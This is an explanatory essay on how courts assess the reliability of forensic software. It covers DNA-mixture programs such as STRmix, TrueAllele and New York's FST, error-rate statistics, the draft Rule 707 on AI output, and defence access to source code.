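The test samples should be as difficult as the one in the case. The difficulty of a DNA mixture depends on how many people contributed, how much DNA there is, how small the suspect's share is, how badly the DNA has degraded, and how many genetic markers the contributors have in common. Difficult test material is available from Boston University, which has released 25,000 profiles from samples with one to five contributors, including some damaged by ultraviolet light and some with 19 times as much DNA from one person as from another.

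A test's design can also make it too easy. In some studies of firearms examiners, the gun that fired each bullet was always among the choices, so an examiner could do well by picking the closest match. PCAST (2017), in an addendum to its report, found that such studies had underestimated false positives and inconclusive results by more than a factor of 100. A test of face-search software has the same weakness if the person sought is always in the photograph collection.

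Neither the people running a test nor anyone they deal with should know the right answers. What analysts hear about a case can influence how they prepare the software's inputs. In a gang-rape case in Georgia, two DNA examiners knew that another suspect had implicated a man as part of a plea bargain, and that prosecutors could use this testimony only if DNA evidence supported it. Both concluded that the man could have contributed to the DNA mixture. Itiel Dror and Greg Hampikian later gave the same DNA data, without the story, to 17 other examiners. Only one agreed, and 12 excluded the man. These examiners interpreted the mixture by eye. Analysts who use probabilistic genotyping have fewer choices to make, but they often still have to estimate how many people contributed, and they should do so before they see the suspect's profile.

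Inconclusive results can make a tool look better than it is. Suppose a program compares 1,000 pairs of samples from different people and returns 800 inconclusive results, 190 correct exclusions and 10 false matches. Its developer can divide 10 by 1,000 and report a false positive rate of 1%. Among the 200 comparisons that produced an answer, the rate is 5%. PCAST recommends giving jurors the 5% figure, because the evidence used against a defendant will usually be a conclusive result. The judge should also ask what the laboratory does with poor samples in real cases. If the testers excluded such samples but the laboratory runs them, neither percentage applies.

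A study's report should name the software version and settings, because changing either can alter results drastically. In 2015 the Texas state crime laboratory offered to recalculate old DNA statistics after the FBI corrected small errors in its population data. One figure changed from 1 in 1.4 billion to 1 in 36, mainly because laboratories had changed how they did the calculation, including how they treated genetic markers that fail to show up in a sample. The corrected data had little effect. The state listed more than 24,000 mixture cases for possible review. These calculations used an older method than probabilistic genotyping, but a software update or a new setting can have the same kind of effect. A laboratory that has changed either one since its validation study should show that it retested the tool.

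The operator's skill needs testing too. In one experiment, 19 DNA experts received the same profiles from a mock robbery. One excluded the suspect, another reported a match with a 1 in 209 million chance of coincidence, and others called the evidence inconclusive. Laboratories give their staff regular proficiency tests, but these are often easy. The president of the leading American testing company said publicly that "easy tests are favored by the community". Examiners also usually know when they are being tested. A perfect score is therefore weak evidence of how well an examiner will handle a difficult DNA mixture.

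PCAST wants people with no stake in the outcome to conduct or oversee validation studies, with the analysis plan fixed in advance and the data open to other scientists. It also wants separate groups to reach similar results. Its model is drug trials, which the manufacturer pays for but independent doctors run. A judge need not dismiss a study because the developer funded it or even carried it out, since developers ought to test their own products. It matters more who decided which samples to leave out, and whether an outsider can get the raw results and recount the errors.

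### What prosecutors and forensic scientists objected to

The Justice Department, which runs federal prosecutions, said on the day the report appeared that PCAST had overlooked numerous published studies that seemed to meet PCAST's own criteria. The department said this discredited the report as a thorough evaluation. PCAST asked the department and others to name the missing studies. It received 26 responses citing more than 400 papers, most of which it had already reviewed, and it did not change its conclusions. In late December the department told PCAST that it had no further studies to suggest.

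The FBI (2016) response raises better objections. The bureau complained that PCAST had created its own criteria for scientific validity without showing that scientists accept them, and had then applied them inconsistently. It also said that PCAST contradicted a National Academy of Sciences report by insisting that proficiency testing is the only way to establish validity as applied.

The idea that a claim about error rates needs a measurement predates PCAST, and people expect one even for a pregnancy test. But how many studies are enough, and how large they must be, is partly a matter of judgement. PCAST conceded something like this in its addendum. It had found only one properly designed study of firearms examiners and thought that science required at least two. Yet it left judges to decide whether one good study, together with several flawed ones, met the legal standard in Rule 702, which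 doesn't specify a number of studies.

Some forensic organisations argued that they could establish validity without testing whether examiners get the right answer. They cited training, experience, accreditation and research on how much fingerprints or shoe soles vary, but none explained how these could establish an examiner's error rate. A committee of fingerprint specialists compared forensic science to medicine, where doctors often rely on experience. PCAST replied that a doctor acts with the patient's consent and for the patient's benefit, and that the law requires an expert's testimony, but not a doctor's decisions, to rest on reliable methods.

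The same committee worried that endless accuracy tests would use up money needed to make fingerprint comparison less subjective. PCAST agreed that once a method had passed good tests, as fingerprint comparison had, money was better spent on research into objective methods.

The American Congress of Forensic Science Laboratories (2016) protested that the report portrayed commonly used disciplines unfavourably, including the analysis of complex DNA mixtures. Common use counts towards admissibility under *Frye*, but a method can be common among laboratories and still be bad.

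Much of this dispute was about human judgement, and it is less of an obstacle to testing software. Testers can run a program on thousands of samples without recruiting thousands of examiners. PCAST estimated that a laboratory could prepare and process hundreds of DNA mixtures within a few weeks.

### What a test with no errors proves

A study that finds no false positives has not shown that the false positive rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no false positives in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

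(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If the true rate were any higher than this bound, a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance of happening.

| Trials with no false positives | 95% upper bound on the false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

PCAST considers four ways of calculating such bounds acceptable. For 100 clean trials, they give upper bounds between 1.9% and 3.2%, a difference too small to matter to a court. PCAST thinks a jury should hear that the rate "could be as high as" the upper bound. A lawyer who says after 300 clean trials that the tool errs 1% of the time is wrong, because the true rate may be far lower.

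The formula assumes the trials are independent. If testers make 300 mixtures from the DNA of the same four people, they learn a lot about those four people and much less about everyone else. PCAST found this problem in studies of four- and five-person mixtures, many of which used only a few sets of contributors.

Suppose a DNA program reports a likelihood ratio of 10 million. If its ratios are calibrated, no more than one non-contributor in 10 million should receive a ratio that high. The ratio is the probability of a result for a contributor divided by its probability for a non-contributor. Averaging over all possible results from non-contributors multiplies each ratio by the second probability, which cancels the denominator and leaves the contributor probabilities. These add up to 1, so the average calibrated ratio for non-contributors is exactly 1. If more than one non-contributor in 10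 million scored 10 million or higher, those scores alone would push the average above 1.

Confirming that limit by testing, with 95% confidence, would take about 30 million comparisons without a single ratio that high. A computer can make that many by comparing each of 3,000 test mixtures with 10,000 invented profiles. But any error the program makes about a mixture can affect all 10,000 of that mixture's comparisons. As a test of how the program handles different mixtures, the study's sample size is therefore much closer to 3,000 than to 30 million.

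The invented profiles also never pass through a laboratory, so testing with them cannot detect a switched tube or a dirty swab. If a laboratory processes 3,000 physical samples from start to finish and gets no false matches, the upper bound on the false match rate is 0.1%. If the process also detects nearly every true contributor, the tests support a likelihood ratio of at least about 1 / 0.001 = 1,000 for a match. The other factor of 10,000 in the reported 10 million has to come from the program's mathematical model.

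A judge need not exclude every large ratio for this reason. Ordinary DNA matching also depends on a model. Analysts multiply the frequencies of separate genetic markers to get a probability too small to observe directly, and PCAST accepted that method for samples from one person. But a judge can require the witness to separate what the tests measured from what the model calculated, and to tell the jury that the reported ratio does not account for laboratory mistakes. The distinction matters greatly when DNA is almost the whole case, though for many verdicts it will not matter much, because a ratio of 1,000 combined with other good evidence is already strong.

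### The list in the draft note to Rule 707

The draft committee note to proposed Rule 707, which Furman sent to the federal rules committee in May 2026, lists what a judge would usually consider before admitting an AI system's output without an expert. The list has no legal force, and the evidence committee planned to study the draft further that autumn. It is still useful because it turns general worries about AI into things a judge can ask a party to produce.

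| What the draft note tells the judge to consider | A document that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Whether the inputs are sufficient, including whether the training data represent the population in the case | A description of the training data by source, date and group, with measured error rates for each relevant group |
| Whether anyone has validated the process in circumstances similar enough to the case | A study report stating the conditions tested, with the laboratory's record of the same conditions for the sample in the case |
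| What records the system keeps and deletes, and whether someone can reproduce or audit the output | A log of the software version, settings, input and time, with the result of a second run from the saved input |
| Whether independent bodies have evaluated the system, and whether they and the opponent have access to it | A test report by a body with no stake in the product, and the full text of the research licence |
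| Whether the opponent has enough information about how and why the process works | A disclosure like an expert's report, covering methods, assumptions, data and known limits |

Data can be representative overall and still leave out the people relevant to a case. The National Physical Laboratory's independent 2025 evaluation of the British police's face-recognition software found a large racial gap in false positives. A vendor could describe its training photographs at length without revealing that gap. A judge should therefore treat a description of the training data as background and rely on error rates measured for people like the person in the case, at the threshold the police used.

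A judge can most easily compare a tool's test conditions with those of the case when the study and the case file use the same measurements. For a face search, these might include the number of pixels between the eyes, the angle of the head and the lighting. A statement that the vendor tested the software on "real-world images" is not enough, because a passport photograph and a frame from a bus camera are both real-world images.

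Records are harder to secure for software that runs on a vendor's servers. The vendor may update or retire a model between the investigation and the trial, and then nobody can repeat the original run, even with the original input. Some programs, including STRmix and TrueAllele, also use random numbers, so two correct runs can give slightly different results. The laboratory should say how much variation it expects and show that the repeat result falls within that range.

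The note refers to "meaningfully available" research licences. "Meaningfully" is important because a licence may cost more than a public defender can pay, exclude anyone working for a defendant, or forbid researchers to publish without the developer's consent. Any of these terms would weaken a vendor's claim that its product is open to independent testing. How much the opponent may see, including whether they may see the source code, is a separate dispute.

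The note sets no maximum error rate and no minimum number of tests. Under the note, if nobody can explain a system's reasoning, the judge should in most cases find that the proponent has not shown it to be reliable. The proponent may overcome this by having an expert explain how developers trained the system and by proving a low error rate, for example with validation studies. For many machine-learning tools, then, admission would depend almost entirely on the quality of the testing.

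### DNA-mixture programs as a test case

An expert usually presents DNA results in court, so Rule 702 would govern them instead of the proposed Rule 707. The two rules have the same reliability requirements. Probabilistic genotyping has a longer public record of testing than most software that courts encounter.

In 2016 PCAST concluded that published studies supported STRmix and TrueAllele for mixtures of three people in which the smallest contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA, provided there was enough DNA overall. It found little evidence beyond that range. For four-person mixtures, it cited two TrueAllele studies that tested 7 and 17 mixtures, and STRmix studies that tested 2 and 3. A medical laboratory validating an important genetic test would typically use hundreds of samples. The programs' developers had also carried out most of the studies. In the Hillary case, the DNA that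 might have been Hillary's made up only about 1% of the mixture, according to PCAST, far below the 20% minimum.

PCAST then met the creators of the two programs, who disagreed about whether testing was needed. John Buckleton, one of the developers of STRmix, agreed that programs should be tested on different kinds of mixture. Mark Perlin of TrueAllele argued that tests were unnecessary because his software's likelihood-ratio approach mathematically could not implicate anyone wrongly. Perlin's argument fails because the mathematics guarantees a sound ratio only if the program makes correct assumptions about DNA data, such as how often a genetic marker disappears from a weak sample or a false one appears beside a true one. Only tests can show whether those assumptions are correct. Perlin had himself co-written a study that tested TrueAllele on known mixtures with up to five contributors.

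In 2018 Jo-Anne Bright and colleagues, a group that included STRmix's developers, pooled the program's internal validation data from 31 laboratories, covering 2,825 mixtures of three to six people. The program separated contributors from non-contributors less well when a person had left little DNA or when more people had contributed. The study largely answered PCAST's complaint about small samples, but not its complaint about independence.

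The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered these issues in *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021). Police in Michigan had found a pistol in a chest in Daniel Gissantaner's house, and his criminal record barred him from having one. STRmix analysed a three-person mixture from the gun, attributed about 7% of the DNA to the smallest contributor, and gave a likelihood ratio of 49 million for Gissantaner. The trial judge excluded the result, and the Sixth Circuit reversed. It found that scientists had tested STRmix on mixtures of known origin, that many peer-reviewed articles supported it, and that laboratories across the country used it. On error rates, it cited a study in which STRmix correctly excluded 99.1% of about 300,000 people known not to have contributed to a mixture.

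That error rate of just under 1% does not fit Gissantaner's result well. It counts every non-contributor whose ratio pointed toward inclusion, and the court noted that most of those ratios were low. False ratios near 49 million should be far rarer, so in this respect the figure is unfair to the prosecution. It may also be unfair to the defendant, because it averages over many mixtures and his supposed share was only 7%. Even if none of the 300,000 had scored near 49 million, the testing could only have shown that the rate of such errors was below about 1 in 100,000. The court had good grounds to call STRmix tested, but an error rate from three-person mixtures with a contributor at around 7% would have been more useful.

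NIST's 2021 draft review concluded that too little data was public for outsiders to assess how reliably laboratories interpreted DNA mixtures. The final version, *DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), includes newer studies and cites 20 published comparisons between DNA programs. It still lists the information that an independent assessor would want before judging a program's likelihood ratios, and it does not recommend any particular program.

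One dispute over the draft concerned its count of the errors in 69 sets of proficiency test results. *Study of CTS DNA Proficiency Tests with Regard to DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Bille, Coble and colleagues, 2022) re-examined that count. Buckleton co-wrote the paper, so a court should not treat it as independent of STRmix. The dispute was possible only because the results were public, which is a good reason to insist on open data.

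Butler and colleagues also distinguish whose DNA is in a sample from how it got there. Laboratories can now get a profile from a few skin cells, which someone may have left by touching an object days earlier or passed on through another person's hands. If a defendant says his DNA reached a gun innocently, even thousands of accurate test results do not bear on his defence.

A 2023 case study by William Thompson in the *Journal of Forensic Sciences* describes the most striking disagreement between programs since Hillary's case. In a federal prosecution, analysts ran STRmix and TrueAllele on the same small DNA sample. STRmix gave a ratio of 24 in favour of the defendant not having contributed. TrueAllele gave a ratio of between 1.2 million and 16.7 million in favour of his having contributed, depending on the population used for comparison. The results differ by a factor of at least 24 × 1.2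 million, or about 29 million.

Thompson went through the results marker by marker to find out why. The programs used different models, estimated different shares for each contributor, and treated faint signals differently. TrueAllele also used what he called an ad hoc procedure to assign ratios at some markers. He concluded that such results depend on many contestable assumptions and that developers need to test their programs on known samples that closely resemble those in real cases.

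The two results are less contradictory than they look. STRmix's result was weak evidence that the defendant was not a contributor. If STRmix is calibrated for samples like this one, as many as one true contributor in 24, about 4%, could get a ratio that far in the wrong direction. TrueAllele's result was a much stronger claim, because a calibrated program would give a ratio of 1.2 million or more to at most one non-contributor in 1.2 million. Both programs may be calibrated, and TrueAllele may have got more information out of the faint signals. Or TrueAllele may have treated noise as DNA, and its ratios for such samples may be far too high.

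It would help a judge choose between these explanations if someone who works for neither company ran both programs on mixtures made from known people, with as little DNA and as small a minor contributor as the sample in the case. If TrueAllele gave ratios in the millions to people who had contributed nothing, the judge would have good reason to exclude its result. If it did not, and the test was large enough to have caught such errors, STRmix's weak result would be a poor reason to keep TrueAllele's from the jury. Comparing how many published articles or customers each program has would not help the judge choose, nor would averaging the two ratios.

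## Whether a court must see inside the tool

An independent test of two DNA programs might show that one gives inflated ratios, but it would not show why. Defendants often want to look for the reason themselves. They usually ask for the source code, the instructions the programmers wrote, and developers usually object that it is a trade secret. Courts disagree about whether a defendant needs the code. The answer depends heavily on the kind of tool and on what else the defendant can examine.

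### Four kinds of access

| What the opponent gets | Errors it can reveal | Errors it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Coding slips, undocumented functions, departures from the published method | Wrong inputs, and how often the tool errs in practice |
| Training data and parameters | Groups missing from the data, mislabelled examples, badly chosen settings | Coding slips, and whether this particular result is right |
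| An explanation of this output | A wrong input, or an irrelevant factor that drove the result | Whether the method works in general |
| Permission to run the tool on one's own tests | False matches on known samples, results that swing when an input changes | Faults that the tests do not trigger, and the cause of any error |

Source code is most useful when programmers wrote the rules that produce the result, as they did for breath testers and DNA software. It is much less useful for a face-recognition program that learned from examples, because the code mostly describes how to train and run a neural network. What the network learned is stored in millions of numbers called parameters, and nobody can tell from reading them why two faces matched. The training photographs are easier to examine, though only testing can show whether a gap in them causes errors.

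William Thompson's marker-by-marker comparison of STRmix and TrueAllele is a good example of explaining a single output because it showed where the two programs' results diverged. Explanations of an opaque model often come from a second, simpler program that approximates it, and they can be wrong about what the model did.

Running the tool lets the opposing party test how the result changes under different assumptions. If an analyst told a DNA program that three people contributed to a mixture, the defence can rerun it with four and see whether the likelihood ratio falls sharply. To do this properly, the defence needs the original data and the same version of the software.

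### The argument that testing is enough

In *Commonwealth v. Foley* (2012), a Pennsylvania appeals court accepted TrueAllele's results without disclosure of its code, reasoning that scientists can validate a program whose code is secret. Many other courts have followed it. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. A court needs to know how often a tool gives wrong answers, and can do without knowing why.
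2. Testers can measure this on cases with known answers, where any coding mistake that matters will show up as wrong answers.
3. The tests cover cases like the one before the court.
4. The laboratory used the same version of the tool as the testers.
5. Any fault that escapes such tests is too rare or too small to affect a verdict.

If all of these are true, reading the code adds nothing. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years, with good evidence that it worked, before anyone discovered how. Reading code is also slow. TrueAllele's creator, Mark Perlin, estimated that reading its 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour would take one person about eight and a half years.

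The main reply is that testing can miss faults. Nobody knows the correct likelihood ratio for a DNA mixture, so testers will count a correct inclusion even if a mistake makes the program report 2 million where its own formulas give 1 million. The leading decision in favour of disclosure, the New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), relied on this difficulty and called examining the code the closest substitute for a true value. That overstates the value of examining the code, because calibration tests can still reveal ratios that are generally exaggerated, and reading the code shows only whether the program follows its formulas, not whether the formulas suit the sample.

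Tests of software also generalise less well than tests of physical things. A bridge that holds ten tonnes will hold nine, but a program can handle thousands of samples correctly and fail on a slightly different one because it triggers code the others never reached. The computer scientists Mats Heimdahl and Jeanna Matthews made a similar point to the New Jersey court. Upturn, a group that campaigns on technology and justice, added that the version of TrueAllele used in Pickett's case was newer than every validation study the prosecution had cited.

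### New York's Forensic Statistical Tool

The New York City medical examiner's laboratory built its own DNA-mixture program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), and began using it on cases on 7 April 2011. The next day, staff learned that it had produced a negative likelihood ratio, which is impossible because probabilities cannot be negative. In *People v Burrus*, Justice Danny Chun (2023) summarised the laboratory's account that a programmer making unrelated changes had accidentally deleted a couple of words from a line of code, which made FST use the wrong drop-out rates for some amounts of DNA. Drop-out occurs when a genetic variant in the sample does not show up in the results. The laboratory took FST offline, restored the line and added a rule to prevent negative ratios.

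Each variant at a genetic marker has an estimated frequency in the population. Under the new rule, if the variants found in the sample at a marker have frequencies adding up to 0.97 or more, FST gives that marker a ratio of 1. Because the program multiplies the ratios for separate markers, this has the same effect as ignoring the marker, which can hurt an innocent suspect. Suppose his other markers give a combined ratio of 50, but at the last marker he has rare variants that are absent from the sample, which gives a ratio of 0.1. The full result would be 50 × 0.1 = 5, but if FST ignores the last marker, it reports 50.

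The laboratory added the rule after it had validated FST, and it did not repeat the full validation. It reran some of the earlier samples and checked 1,246 profiles of people who had not contributed to them. Outsiders learned of the rule after a 2016 court order in a federal case let Nathaniel Adams, a systems engineer working for the defence, read the code.

Experts disagree about how much harm the rule did. Matthews and her co-authors, who included the defence lawyer in *Burrus*, ran the program after its code became public. They found that the rule affected 104 of 439 samples (23.7%) and pushed results towards including people who had not contributed. Craig O'Connor, an assistant director at the laboratory, testified that the rule could move a ratio slightly up or down and that the vast majority of non-contributors still scored well below 1. New York's DNA subcommittee, which had approved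 FST, found no merit in a 2017 complaint about the changes, but it did not decide whether the rule was a material alteration. The New Jersey Appellate Division wrote that the code review had shown FST to be unreliable, but this evidence does not establish that.

FST is still a clear counterexample to the premise that laboratories use the validated version. In the original validation, only 0.03% of more than half a million comparisons with non-contributors gave a ratio above 1, but that was before the change. A defence expert who did not know about the rule would have had no reason to test for it. Reading the code exposed the rule, and running the program then showed how often it mattered. A public log of changes could also have exposed it, years earlier and at much less cost.

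### STRmix in Queensland

The coding errors found in STRmix in Queensland in 2015 are a weaker argument for inspection than FST, although lawyers often cite the two together. The New Jersey Appellate Division wrote at the start of its opinion that analysts discovered errors after STRmix's code had to be disclosed, but much later it conceded that testing had detected them first.

The program's developers published a rebuttal, STRmix (2021). They said that laboratory analysts noticed the Queensland error while using the software. Critics had described false results in 60 criminal cases, but the developers said that not all 60 results had changed. The laboratory reissued 24 statements, all before the cases came to court. Some of the 24 ratios stayed the same because Australian laboratories do not report ratios above 100 billion. In a brief for the State of New Jersey, prosecutors later made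 the same complaint and accused Heimdahl of misciting a newspaper article about the errors.

STRmix's developers counted 14 coding errors found after release. People found three by noticing an odd result and the other 11 through parallel calculation, in which a person works out the program's intermediate results separately and compares them. Three outside inspections of the code had found no error that affected performance, even though some of these errors were present at the time. These are the company's own figures, and reviewers who have signed confidentiality terms may be unable to contradict them. Adams testified in a Washington State case that he had learned important things from STRmix's code that he could not have learned anywhere else.

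The Queensland error also weakens the case for relying on testing. It had been in the software since 2012, through nearly three years of validation and casework. The developers found 22 instances in more than 20,000 cases from South Australia and New Zealand, a rate of about 0.11%. At that rate, a validation study of 300 mixtures has only a 28% chance of including an affected sample (1 − 0.9989^300). Even then, the testers might not notice the error, because the altered ratio would look plausible. But the changes were small, which supports the premise that faults missed by testing seldom affect a verdict.

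For DNA software, the defence should therefore get the program's formulas, its intermediate results, a log of changes and a working copy of the version used in the case. An expert can use these to run independent calculations and compare versions without seeing secret code. But a developer who hides a change can leave it out of the log. If the result is central to the prosecution and these materials are missing or inconsistent, the court should order access to the code.

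### How courts have ruled on DNA software

Corey Pickett was charged with murder after a 2017 shooting in Jersey City. TrueAllele linked him to DNA on a revolver and a ski mask. The trial judge refused to order full access to the code, but the New Jersey Appellate Division reversed. New Jersey's *Frye* test required general acceptance among the relevant scientists, and the court held that these included computer scientists as well as DNA specialists. Of 36 validation studies, only seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and Perlin had written six of those. None of the studies examined whether the code correctly carried out the published method.

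Under the ruling, to get the code, a defendant has to show a particularised need. The judge considers whether the request has a rational basis, including expert support; how specific it is; how a protective order could safeguard the company's property; and anything unusual about the case. Pickett met this test with a 24-page declaration from Adams. In an earlier New Jersey case about software for comparing bullets, the same court set aside a disclosure order because the defence had offered nothing concrete to justify it.

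Prosecutors had offered to let Pickett's expert, Adams, inspect the code under supervision and take only handwritten notes. The terms included an automatic $1 million penalty for any breach and $3 million of insurance. The court found these terms unreasonable. It pointed out that Perlin himself had estimated that reading the code would take eight and a half years, which showed how little an expert could learn by reading alone. Adams wanted to compile and run the code. Prosecutors asked the court to reconsider, according to Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head*.

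New York's highest court reached the opposite result in *People v. Wakefield* (2022). John Wakefield had been convicted of strangling a man after TrueAllele linked him to DNA on an amplifier cord. The court held that validation studies and general acceptance among DNA scientists were enough to admit the results under *Frye*, and that Wakefield had not shown a particular need for the code. It also rejected his claim that the code was a witness he had a right to confront. Perlin had testified, and the defence could cross-examine him.

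A federal appeals court sided with New York in March 2026. In *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, Judge Bove (2026) upheld the use of a TrueAllele ratio of 11.5 trillion that connected Anderson to a gun. He wrote that the issue under *Daubert* was whether the defence could test the method, and that it could. The prosecution had given the defence the algorithm, a log of changes and bug fixes, and a chance to run TrueAllele on about 27,000 other DNA profiles. The developer had also run the data through five unaffiliated programs, which gave similar ratios.

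This last check is good evidence against a serious coding error in Anderson's result, because five separate teams are unlikely to have made the same mistake. The court also suggested that the defence could have compared TrueAllele's change log with the code of other programs, but this is less convincing, because another program's code cannot show whether TrueAllele follows its own formulas. The defence's main argument was weak too. Its expert cited an average of six errors per thousand lines of code, which implies about 1,000 errors in TrueAllele's 170,000 lines but does not show that any of them changes a likelihood ratio.

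*Pickett* and *Anderson* are more alike than their results suggest, because both courts asked whether the defence could find out if the software works as its developer claims. Anderson's lawyers had much more information to work with. *Appellate Decisions* (2026), a tally by TrueAllele's developer, Cybergenetics, lists nine appeals, all of which affirmed TrueAllele's reliability. *Pickett* cannot be one of them, because it decided only what the defence may see before a judge rules on reliability.

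### Face searches, risk scores and seized data

Source code matters less in *State v. Arteaga* (2023), another decision of New Jersey's appeals court. Police investigating a robbery had a security camera image run through a face search. The search returned Francisco Arteaga as a possible match, and an eyewitness then picked out his photograph. NACDL's *Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707* (2026), a comment by the American association of criminal defence lawyers, breaks such a search into steps: someone chooses a picture, edits it, selects a database, runs an algorithm, and reviews the candidates. Neither the code nor the vendor's accuracy figures would show, for example, that an analyst had altered the picture before searching.

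The court ordered prosecutors to disclose information about the program, its design and operation, and the databases. Prosecutors have a constitutional duty to hand over evidence that favours the defence, and the court reasoned that it could not tell whether this material did so until someone had seen it. This reasoning avoids a problem in many disclosure disputes, where defendants must prove that hidden information would help them before they can see it.

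Wisconsin's supreme court did not require disclosure in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis argued that using a COMPAS risk score at his sentencing violated due process because the developer would not reveal how it weighed the factors. The court held that he could check the score's accuracy well enough by reviewing the information that went into it, which came from his own answers and public records. It allowed judges to consider COMPAS, but not to use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required a written warning that the company keeps its method secret.

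Someone who checks a tool's inputs may find a mistake but not learn whether it matters. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler describes the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York who was refused parole in 2016 despite a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation. He found a wrong answer among the inputs to his COMPAS score, but he could not show how much it had raised the score because the weights were secret. Rerunning the program with the answer corrected would have shown him immediately, without requiring the company to reveal its formula.

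In *Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights dealt with access to the data behind an output. Turkish courts had convicted Yüksel Yalçınkaya, a teacher, of belonging to an armed terrorist organisation, mainly because records showed that he had used ByLock, an encrypted messaging app. Intelligence officers had obtained the app's server data, and the defence never received the raw data about him. People could be wrongly identified as ByLock users, and in December 2017 Turkish prosecutors acknowledged that more than 11,000 phone numbers had been connected to the app's servers without their users' knowledge.

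The court found a violation of the right to a fair trial because the Turkish courts did not explain why the raw data was withheld and did not respond to the defendant's request for an independent examination. It did not hold that defendants always have a right to raw data, since a state may have legitimate reasons to withhold some of it. ByLock's source code would have been of little use to the defendant, because the dispute was about whether the records had been attributed to the right person and whether anyone had altered them.

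### Trade secrets

Wexler argues in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) that courts should not recognise a trade-secret privilege in criminal trials. Trade-secret law protects businesses from competitors, and criminal defendants are not competitors. If there is a risk of leaks, a judge can issue a protective order that limits who sees the material and punishes misuse. Courts do this routinely in civil cases between rival companies, which have much more to gain from a leak. Defendants must already show that information is relevant before they can obtain it by subpoena, so a privilege mainly keeps out material that might have helped them.

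Developers reply that one leak could destroy the value of their product, which leads to the argument that disclosure would discourage companies from developing forensic tools. Perlin told the New Jersey court that at least ten other groups had developed similar software and that competitors would pay for his code. He also thought reviewing the code was unnecessary because his company lets people test the program and publishes its methods.

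Wexler has the stronger argument. The makers of STRmix, which competes in the same market, offer its code to defence experts under a confidentiality agreement. The New Jersey court also cited a model order, used by a federal court in California in patent cases, that lets experts print portions of source code and contains no automatic financial penalty. TrueAllele's developer now says in a statement on Police1 that it offers legal teams a working copy of the software and confidential access to the code. Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable* reports that defence experts had reviewed the code before *Anderson*. The practical dispute is increasingly about the terms of access, including whether an expert may run the code and who pays for the time.

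Abolishing the trade secret privilege would help defendants less than it might seem, because a judge can still refuse disclosure on the ground that testing the tool is enough. In *Anderson*, the court refused access because it considered the code unnecessary for testing the method, and its reasoning did not depend on secrecy.

### Models that people can read

Brandon Garrett, a law professor, and Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, would avoid much of this conflict by changing the tools. In *The Right to a Glass Box* (2024), they argue that governments should use interpretable models in criminal justice unless they can justify a black box. A person can follow how an interpretable model gets from input to output. Rudin has long argued that such models are often as accurate as opaque ones, especially for data that fits into a table, such as ages and criminal records.

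Her best-known example is a rule that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On the Broward County data, this rule was about as accurate as COMPAS, which can use more than 100 pieces of information. With a rule like this, someone in Rodríguez's position could correct the wrong answer and work out the new prediction by hand.

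This argument is strong for risk scores, where secrecy does not seem to improve accuracy. It is weaker for images, because the most accurate face-recognition programs are neural networks and no short list of rules performs nearly as well. Rudin and her colleagues have built image classifiers that identify a bird by pointing to similar parts of training pictures. A face-recognition program could likewise point to two noses that look alike, but the court would not learn from this how often different people have noses that similar.

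Another objection is that being able to read a model does not necessarily make people better at catching its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked volunteers to predict flat prices with a model's help. Those who could see the model's workings were worse at noticing its large errors, possibly because they had too much information to take in. But the volunteers had no lawyer or expert looking for faults on their behalf, so the result applies better to an unaided judge than to a contested trial. A readable model can still be inaccurate or unfair, so it needs testing as much as any other.

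The May 2026 draft of Rule 707 takes a middle position. Furman reported that some commenters wanted an expert in every case involving AI output, while others thought unbiased validation tests could be enough. The draft ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but allows other proof in exceptional circumstances. Under its committee note, a system that nobody can explain would usually fail to meet the rule's standard, unless an expert shows how it was trained and the proponent proves that it rarely makes errors.

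The note compares such a system to a human expert who relies on experience and must explain how that experience leads to a reliable conclusion. The comparison is imperfect because a lawyer can ask a human expert about the case at hand, while an account of a system's training describes only how the system learned. Such an account can reveal that a group was missing from the data, but not why the system matched two particular faces. The draft also does not require anyone to disclose training data, but treats the opponent's lack of information as a reason for the judge to doubt the evidence. NACDL argues that a rule without disclosure duties is likely to be ineffective because, without disclosure, the opponent cannot challenge the technology or explain it to a jury. In the case of FST, for example, an expert could truthfully have described how the laboratory built the program and reported its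 low error rate without mentioning that the laboratory had since changed the calculation.

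## Who must prove that the machine was right

When nobody can show whether a program worked properly, the result depends on which side has the burden of proof. American federal courts require a party who offers an expert's opinion to show that it is probably reliable. English criminal courts instead presume that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it was not.

### How a presumption can end human review

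Courts in England presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary, so a prosecutor who offers a computer record does not have to call a witness to say that the computer worked. If the defence can point to evidence of a relevant fault, the presumption no longer applies and the prosecutor must prove that the record is reliable. The prosecutor must prove guilt whether or not the presumption applies.

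The party relying on the machine usually holds the evidence of any fault. Suppose a shopkeeper runs a post office counter, and the accounting system reports that £5,000 is missing. She knows that she did not take it, but she does not know whether other branches have had the same problem, whether engineers have logged a bug, or whether someone changed her accounts remotely. If she asks for records that would tell her, the other side can reply that she is fishing because she has not identified a fault, which she cannot do without the records.

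In that position, it is quite possible that nobody checks the output. The prosecutor has no duty to prove it correct, and the defendant lacks the means to test it. The judge therefore has no dispute to decide, and the jury hears a figure without hearing any reason to doubt it.

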